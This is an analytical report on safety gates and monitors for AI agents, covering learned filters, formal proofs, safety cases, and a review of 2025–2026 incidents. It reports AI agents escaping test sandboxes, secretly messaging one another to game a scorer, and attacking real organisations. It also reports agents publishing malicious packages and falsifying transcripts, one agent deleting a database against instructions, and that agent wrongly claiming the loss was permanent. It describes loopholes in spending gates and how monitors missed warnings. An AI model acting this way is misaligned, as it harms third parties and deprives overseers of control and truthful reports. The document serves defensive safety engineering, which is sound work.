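Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees that if the conversation starts in a state the monitor considers safe, and the person behaves within the predicted limits, the system will never enter a state that the AI recognises as a failure. As with Black-Box Simplex, a poor backup leads to more interventions but doesn't break the guarantee, provided the monitor correctly predicts what the backup will do. The guarantee covers only failures the AI recognises, so if the AI doesn't know that the bowl is metal, the theorem can hold while the microwave catches fire. Bajcsy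 and Fisac didn't build or test the filter.

Pandya and colleagues (including both Bajcsy and Fisac) built a version called ReGuard by retraining a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The state is the model's encoding of a text description, such as a shopping page or the positions of a car and the obstacles around it. The danger value starts from a margin ℓ, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the amount left in the budget. The value of a state is

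V = max over policies (min over time ℓ)

V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the shopping test, only the margin at checkout counted.

ReGuard learns this value from simulated outcomes, so nobody has to label individual actions as safe or dangerous. For an action a in state z, the basic training formula is

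Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ′ + γ × min(ℓ′, best Q in the next state)

where ℓ′ is the margin after the action and γ is 0.99. If the car will be 3 metres clear after the action but the best value available from there is −1, then Q is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, and the monitor rejects the action. The backup picks the action with the highest Q.

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed, so it could steer but not stop. The table shows what happened when each system did all the steering.

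| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training, with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models were not trained for this task, and newer ones might do better. The comparison with a system trained on another model's judgments about what might cause a crash is more informative, because it suggests that training on actual crashes works better.

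The researchers then used ReGuard to filter other models' driving and compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier whose only response to danger is to stop. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the car crashed, and it didn't help any more cars reach the goal. Adding a good steering policy as a backup barely helped, because LlamaGuard had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash on the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

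The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without the 150 hours of training.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. Its interventions raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the simulated driver responded only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to put its instructions in capitals. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the right action itself.

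### Learned and proved recoverable sets

If a set of states has been proved recoverable, the vehicle can recover from every state in it, as long as the model of the vehicle is right. A learned set can be wrong about individual states, and its test score is only an average. ReGuard's monitor accepted 99% of the actions from which its backup could recover, but it also accepted 44% of those from which the backup failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the backup's ability to recover, and they offer no formal guarantee.

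If the backup has been proved to work from every state in a set, each safe step leads to another state in that set, so the number of steps doesn't matter. When the set is learned instead, even a small chance of accepting a fatal action at each step adds up over a long task.

The training formula also introduces an error, because γ makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the car stays 3 metres clear until an unavoidable crash, which has a margin of −1. If the crash is n steps away and γ is 0.99, the formula gives 3 − 4 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive when n is 29 or more. Even a perfectly trained monitor would then classify the state as safe, although the crash is unavoidable. Setting γ at 0.999 would raise the threshold to 288 steps, but an agent can make that many tool calls in one task.

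A filter also can't use information that its representation leaves out. If the text that describes an invoice omits the account number, a genuine invoice and a fraudulent copy look identical to the filter, so it must accept both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies this problem in robots that plan from images. The design that gave the filter its own separately trained representation refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals of the three tested.

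Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that these still allow very rare but catastrophic failures. Statistical methods can bound how often a filter fails, but only under conditions like those in the test, and a fraudster can look for conditions the test didn't cover.

ReGuard also needs a simulator that shows the result of each action. This is easy for a shopping cart, where the program can add up the prices, but for the leaked account details the simulator would have to predict what the stranger does with them.

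## Did recent agent incidents leave time to intervene?

A leak can't be undone, but it may be one step in a series, and stopping the agent before the next step could still prevent much of the harm. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's staff investigated a related alert two weeks before the first secrets leaked.

The table compares six incidents, with times in UTC. The last column is partly inference because the published accounts give less detail about recovery than about the attacks.

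| Incident | First unauthorised action | First known harm | Who noticed, and when | What stopped it | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Internet access on 8 July 2026, after related activity from May | Break-in at an outside application on 9 July; Hugging Face secrets leak on 11 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face's response; many runs had already ended for unknown reasons | Servers and passwords replaced; copied data and code can't be recalled |
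| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a company's systems | Time unknown | Time unknown; credentials and several hundred database rows exposed | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | No known intervention | Passwords replaceable; exposure permanent |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Time unknown | Within about an hour of publication | The package registry, within about an hour; Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | The registry removed the package | Later downloads prevented; 15 systems had already run it |
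| An internal Claude model enters a company's application | Time unknown | Time unknown | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | The agent stopped itself | Unknown |
| Agents in UK government tests target real people | Time unknown | None known | Test staff; delay unknown | Staff contained it within about an hour of discovery | Malicious code never accepted; messages already sent |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database | July 2025 | The same call | The customer; delay unknown | Nothing left to stop | Database restored |

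### Three days before the first leak

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

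METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had instead inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test that Hugging Face had no part in running.

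The attack developed slowly at first, according to OpenAI's event log. The agents reached the open internet at 00:06 on 8 July. They broke into an outside application at 08:30 the next day, and on 10 July they found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens. They first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours after reaching the internet. The person in the email example, who needed ten minutes to notice and cancel a message, would have had plenty of time.

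The step that caused the leak was much faster. The agents uploaded a dataset at 04:35 and had the secrets three minutes later. By 05:04 they had posted working credentials on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. A monitor that looked only for leaked secrets would have been too late to prevent the leak, but would have had 26 minutes to stop the credentials from spreading.

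Most of the attack came after the leak. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later, and downloaded source code early on 13 July. If Hugging Face had noticed the leak within an hour, closed the weakness and replaced its credentials, it might have prevented both. This is an inference, and the agents might have found another route because they had several other ways of working.

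noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded in Hugging Face's reconstruction took place on Saturday, 11 July. That is an average of more than five a minute. At that rate, a responder who took an hour to act would have allowed about 320 more actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. According to its later timeline, the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets, apparently all connected with cybersecurity tests. Replacing a stolen password makes the copy useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for source code that somebody has already downloaded.

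OpenAI didn't stop this attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating a different alert. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

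### Alerts that didn't lead to a stop

OpenAI had detected parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service and made it unavailable. After finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, responders took it offline and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet realised that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks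 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others.

On 27 June, the problem was detected in time, but the responders made the wrong decision. The right decision was harder to see then than it is now, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking. The responders may have mistaken a real warning for normal test activity.

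Even a correct decision can take too long. On 19 July, agents from another test run were attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert arrived at 12:03, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store at 14:43. Stopping the tests within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented this. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

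OpenAI took even longer to learn that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal. They did so in June 2026, and OpenAI found out in August, at least a month later.

### Records that nobody had read

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its test records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same company.

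Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before. The evidence was easy to find, and most of the delay came before anyone looked for it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

Continuous monitoring would be harder than this suggests. Only six of the 141,006 runs were real incidents, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless runs would produce about 2,800 false alarms, or 470 for each real incident. Anthropic could look for runs that had reached the internet, which was supposed to be impossible. Ordinary agents use the internet routinely, so a monitor for them can't rely on such a simple sign.

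Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false. Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that its target was real, but that didn't make it stop. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it recognised that the company was not part of the exercise and stopped.

Relying on the newer model's behaviour as a safeguard would be unwise. Anthropic warns that the comparisons weren't controlled, and the model stopped only after it had broken in.

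### When one call did the damage

Anthropic's remaining incident is closer to the leaked email. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into its systems.

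Publication was the commit point, because computers install packages automatically and a package can do harm without anyone reading it. Removing the package protected anyone who hadn't installed it but couldn't undo the 15 installations.

There was time to intervene before the upload. Claude worked hard to get the account it needed, and early in the run it noted in its reasoning that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. A monitor reading this reasoning might have alerted somebody before the package existed, but it might also have reached the same wrong conclusion.

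In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported an even more sudden incident. A coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from written instructions, had deleted his live production database after he told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback worked when he tried it.

Faster monitoring couldn't have prevented this deletion, because the call that violated the instruction was also the one that deleted the data. The data could be recovered because a copy had been saved. The agent wrongly said the loss was permanent, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might not have tried to recover the data. This is a reason not to let the agent judge whether an action can be undone.

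### A maintainer who said no

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its misuse filters off, took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created a second online identity to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected it. Open-source projects commonly require a maintainer's approval, so the agent's proposal had to pass a gate that nobody had designed for AI agents. One rejection is weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such code, especially given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

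According to Scientific American, AISI discovered the activity when its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, but that doesn't show how long the agents had already been active. Willison quotes AISI as saying it knows of no real-world harm. Still, the agents had sent malicious files to real people, and AISI couldn't unsend them. If somebody had opened one, a quick response to the alert might have been too late.

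### What could have caught these incidents?

What follows is inference, because nobody has rerun the incidents with different safeguards.

The simplest measure would have been to limit where the agents could connect, and OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they had done so. In terms of the earlier comparison between the margin d and the largest possible step M, they assumed M was small because an agent without internet access can't harm anybody outside. But OpenAI's agents broke out and Anthropic's had an open connection by mistake, so M was much larger than either company thought. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests could have exposed its mistake.

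A gate could also have checked each target against a list of permitted ones. For a hacking test, this is easier than judging whether an action looks dangerous, because the assigned work looks dangerous too. OpenAI reports that the filters on its public products would have flagged its agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. The filters would have prevented the attack only by blocking the test too, so this doesn't show that they can distinguish permitted hacking from a real attack.

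OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its gate for coding agents, on a set of runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is more encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the result doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. Because the 700 agents shared discoveries, a single dangerous call that the gate missed could have helped all of them. A gate also checks only the calls that pass through it, and these agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

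A hold would have suited the malicious package best. If Anthropic had required a person to approve every publication before it went out, the reviewer would have seen an agent in a supposedly sealed test trying to release software publicly, and she wouldn't have needed to understand the code. A hold would have protected the deleted database only if Lemkin had reviewed the command before it ran. A rule blocking all changes to live data would have been more reliable.

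Holds would have worked less well against the attack on Hugging Face, because no reviewer could keep up with thousands of actions a day. Faster monitoring suits that attack better. Responders had days to act, and stopping the whole test on 8, 9 or 10 July would have prevented the leak.

Monitors need accurate records too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to show a different command from the one they had run. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors see.

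### What the companies changed

OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions used to concentrate on internal coding work, but now also covers training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

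At their average rate on 11 July, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in that hour. They would have had time to share the leaked credentials, but probably not to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, a step they reached much later. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible given the 76 hours available, but it is based on a retrospective test of OpenAI's own system, and the company gives no false-alarm rate.

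The change in the default may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders must stop a test unless they can show the alert is false. The rule could still fail if they decide that strange behaviour is normal for a hacking test, as the June responders may have done. Stopping one agent would also have made little difference to the other 699. OpenAI is working on tools to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, and on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

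Hugging Face's equivalent change is to page a responder within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. Anthropic plans to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside testing partners more rigorously, but it gives no target times.

The laboratories can reasonably stop a test on weak evidence, because an interruption usually wastes only time and money. A false alarm can do more harm to a firm whose agent is halfway through moving its orders to a new database.

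Stopping the agents may not be enough either. By 19 July, the runs that had attacked Hugging Face were over, but they had left signing keys in a shared store inside OpenAI. Agents using a different model found the keys that day and used them to regain administrator access.

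## What can be proved about a gate, compared with a vehicle's backup?

OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their test agents couldn't reach the internet, and both were wrong. A proof that a gate is safe would have to list that belief among its premises, where someone could check it. Engineers write such proofs for vehicles, and most of the argument also applies to gates. The hard parts are predicting what an action will do and stating exactly what is allowed.

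### The same induction with different premises

Both proofs work by induction. The system is safe at the start, and if it is safe at one check, it is safe at the next, so it is safe at every check. The table shows what engineers have to establish in each case.

| | Vehicle | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The vehicle is in the recoverable set | The firm is in an allowed state |
| Authority | The monitor can replace any command | Every effect the agent can have passes through the gate |
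| Check | The monitor hands over before a command could take the vehicle out of the recoverable set | The gate approves a call only if every predicted result is allowed |
| Fallback | The backup keeps the vehicle in the recoverable set | Refusing the call leaves the firm in an allowed state |
| Model | The real motion stays within the model's error bounds | The real result is one of the predicted results |

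For the gate, let A be the set of allowed states, and let P(s, a) be every state that might follow if the agent makes call a in state s. The gate approves the call only if

P(s, a) ⊆ A

which means that every state in P(s, a) is also in A. If the firm is in A before the call, it is still in A afterwards, whether the gate approves the call or refuses it. The same is true of the next call, and so on for as many calls as the agent makes. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works.

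A has to exclude states that are harmless now but lead to harm if nobody acts, such as one where an email that would leak information is waiting in the outbox. In effect, A is a recoverable set whose backup is doing nothing, so the proof fails wherever doing nothing is unsafe, as in the half-finished database migration.

The authority premise failed at OpenAI in July, when agents reached the internet through a service for installing software. Even a perfect gate on the email tool would not have prevented this.

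For a vehicle, the rule is usually a short formula. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft at the same altitude. If the aircraft are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the rule is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0

and anybody with the two positions can check it. The model is harder to get right. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The usual remedy is to put the deviation into the model. For example, the definition of a permanently safe sequence that Mehmood and colleagues use requires it to stay safe under every disturbance in a stated set. A gust stronger than any in the set would still break the proof. For a gate, engineers have to describe everything that might follow from a tool call, and how hard that is depends on the call.

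### A spending cap

Suppose the owner gives the agent a total budget of £400. The gate keeps a ledger with the total spent so far, S. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the gate approves the payment only if

a > 0 and S + a ≤ 400

and adds a to S before the payment leaves. S starts at zero. An approved payment leaves it at 400 or less, and a refused one doesn't change it. So S never exceeds 400, however the agent behaves.

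Without the condition a > 0, an agent that had spent the whole £400 could enter a payment of −£200, bring S down to 200, and spend £200 more. Two copies of the agent could also break the cap if the gate checked and recorded payments in separate steps. With S at 350, each copy could ask to pay £50, both requests could pass the check before either was recorded, and the firm would spend £450.

The proof covers only the ledger, and the owner's bank account can lose more than the ledger shows. A payment in euros may cost more if the pound falls before it settles, which the gate can allow for by counting foreign payments at a deliberately high exchange rate. A £20 payment that starts a monthly subscription costs £240 over a year. The bank could refuse every later charge that the gate hasn't approved, which puts those charges under the cap too. The remaining premises are about the bank's software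 and the firm's contract with the bank, which somebody can inspect.

The £400 cap allows payments to fraudsters as well as to real suppliers. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Proving that the gate enforces the cap is only verification. But if the owner chose £400 because she could bear to lose all of it, the cap also gives her a limit on losses that she wants, and nobody has to work out which invoices are genuine.

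### "This email must not mislead the customer"

Suppose the firm keeps the price of a tin of paint at £15 but shrinks the tin from 5 litres to 4. The agent emails customers that the price is still £15. A gate that compares the email with the price list will approve it, since it is true. But the price per litre has risen 25%, from £3 to £3.75, and a customer who doesn't know about the smaller tin will probably think nothing has changed. The same email wouldn't mislead a customer who bought the new tin last week.

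Whether an email is misleading therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. One could try defining it by her beliefs, so that an email misleads her if it makes her more confident of some false statement q:

P(q after reading) > P(q before reading)

This definition is much too broad. An apology for one late delivery might make a customer slightly more confident that the firm is usually late, even if it isn't. To fix it, somebody has to choose which false beliefs matter and how large a change counts, then estimate what each customer believed beforehand. No accepted formal definition makes these choices.

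*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Checking a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, requires a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with a rule that an AI system must never lie.

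They suggest that a model can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier can check each one. This works well for a driverless car, because a pedestrian 20 metres from the road can't reach it within a second whatever she decides. It works badly for the email, because some conceivable reader could misunderstand any message, so a gate that allowed for every reader would refuse every email.

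The firm could instead write a template, such as "From [date], a [size] tin of [product] costs [price]", and let the agent fill it in only from the price list. Engineers could then prove that each email matches the template and the list, and a person would need to judge the wording only once. But the agent could no longer answer a customer's question in its own words.

A looser rule, that every sentence must be true, would leave the agent more freedom. But if its goal were to sell paint, it might learn to write emails that are true but misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a measure that tracks what people want in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

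### Running code and publishing a page

A programming language defines exactly what its programs do. Engineers can prove that a sandbox keeps any program from writing outside one folder or opening a network connection. Proving what a particular program will do is harder, and no method works for every program, but a gate can refuse programs that come without a proof.

The proof also needs a specification to compare the program with. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating software from the language C into Rust. The old program largely serves as the specification, because the new one must do the same thing without certain kinds of security flaw. If the owner asks for a script that finds "our best customers", there is no old program to compare it with, and a script that ranks customers by the wrong column would still stay inside its folder. Even a correct proof about software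 assumes that the hardware works as described, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

For a web page, a gate can prove that every price matches the price list. Searching the page's text can't reliably prove that it reveals no customer's details, because an account number could be spelled out in words. It is better to limit what the agent writing the page can read. If that agent has access only to the price list, and no other agent that has seen the customer files can pass it anything, the page can't contain details from those files. Engineers can state and check these access limits. Judging whether the page misleads anybody is at least as hard as it is for the email, because the firm doesn't know who will read the page.

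### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing alone can't provide these guarantees, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions in use may differ from those in the test. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

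The approach has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification in that model. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world, which is also the gate's authority premise.

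The world model, the specification and the verifier are each rated on a scale. World models run from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Between these are learned simulators that nobody can inspect (Level 1) and models that human experts have fully audited (Level 3). Specifications run from Level 0 to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want. Verifiers run from Level 0 to Level 10. A strong guarantee needs at least Level 8, where engineers know how much of the system they have not yet covered.

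On these scales, the spending cap has a Level 3 specification because somebody wrote it by hand for one limited property. Its verifier reaches Level 10 because the proof is short enough for a person to read. A language-model judge such as the one in Claude Code has a Level 2 specification, written in ordinary language for another AI system to interpret. Its published miss rates come from tests, which put its verifier around Level 1 or 2. Those tests fall well short of a guarantee, but the judge covers far more kinds of action than the cap.

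AI could do much of the work of finding proofs. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People would then have to trust the checker but not the AI that found the proof, much as Simplex lets engineers trust a small monitor instead of a complicated controller.

They also want the deployed system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, disable the AI if it finds them, and let a trusted backup bring the system to a safe state. For an irreversible action, the backup may take over too late.

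### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle. They concede much of this objection for human behaviour, calling it "dubious" to presuppose a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate. Even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

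One of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. An agent that makes 10,000 calls with ε at one in 10,000 has a guarantee of only 37%. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an ε of about one in a million. The firm would need about 3 million correct predictions in a row in testing to show that with 95% confidence. For misleading emails, the firm would first need a way to tell when a prediction was wrong.

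They also reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This reply seems weaker. To carry out a plan, an AI needs to find one course of action that works, while a verifier has to account for everything a call might do. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can audit. And many accidents don't need a capable planner, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database with one bad call.

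Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate set for open-ended actions. By their own argument, if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a rule, probably nothing can ensure it.

Their more modest suggestions avoid the problem by choosing narrower rules. They propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials. They also point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system when they can't define it for a component. For example, engineers can formally define not hitting anything, but they have no formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian. The spending cap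 similarly limits the firm's loss without defining a genuine invoice.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build guarantees of this kind. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another agent and keep it within limits agreed for a particular application. ARIA's examples, balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials, are far narrower than the range of tasks an office agent might do. The evidence would be a proof certificate, which ARIA describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification.

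The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI systems into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses in physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, as director.

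As of late 2026, the programme has £59 million of backing and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where £22 million will support eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it isn't evidence that gatekeepers are impossible. The change does move the work towards code, which is easier to specify than the consequences of an agent's actions. A proved sandbox would also better support the premise that every effect passes through the gate, whatever the gate decides.

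Ammann's thesis argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these most carefully. She also describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. With such a rule, a gate could compare the risk of paying a suspicious bill with the risk of missing its deadline, instead of treating refusal as free of risk. Engineers would then also have to model what happens after a refusal. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she wants monitoring during operation to check whether events still fit the model.

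### Arguing from evidence

When nobody can write a full proof, a developer can still make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a report that uses organised reasoning and evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. A safety case can include proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call for one with quantitative guarantees, which could rest on theory, testing or both.

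In its safety case, the small firm could use the proof of the spending cap, plus a check that the bank enforces it, to argue that the agent can't spend more than £400. For misleading emails, it would need a sample. If a person reviewed 300 randomly chosen emails and found none misleading, the true rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An agent that sends 2,000 emails a month could still send about 20 misleading ones. The estimate also depends on what the reviewer counts as misleading, and it may no longer hold when the firm changes its products or the model behind the agent.

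In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such a case is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. For aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for "extremely improbable" failures.

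OpenAI's initial guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include using partly trained models to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach during training. They also recommend agent records that nobody can alter and alerts that automatically pause a run. Attacking the sandbox tests the premise that the agent has no other way out. A failed attack is some evidence for this premise, but a more capable model might find a way out that the attackers missed.

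The guidelines don't cover deployment, so they wouldn't by themselves support a case for an office agent that emails customers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should be isolated from.

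In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted whether the September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. Much depends on who judges the evidence. A regulator with a proof checker can confirm a proof without trusting the company that wrote it, but must still examine the premises. With a safety case, somebody has to decide whether the tests were hard enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says its decisions may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
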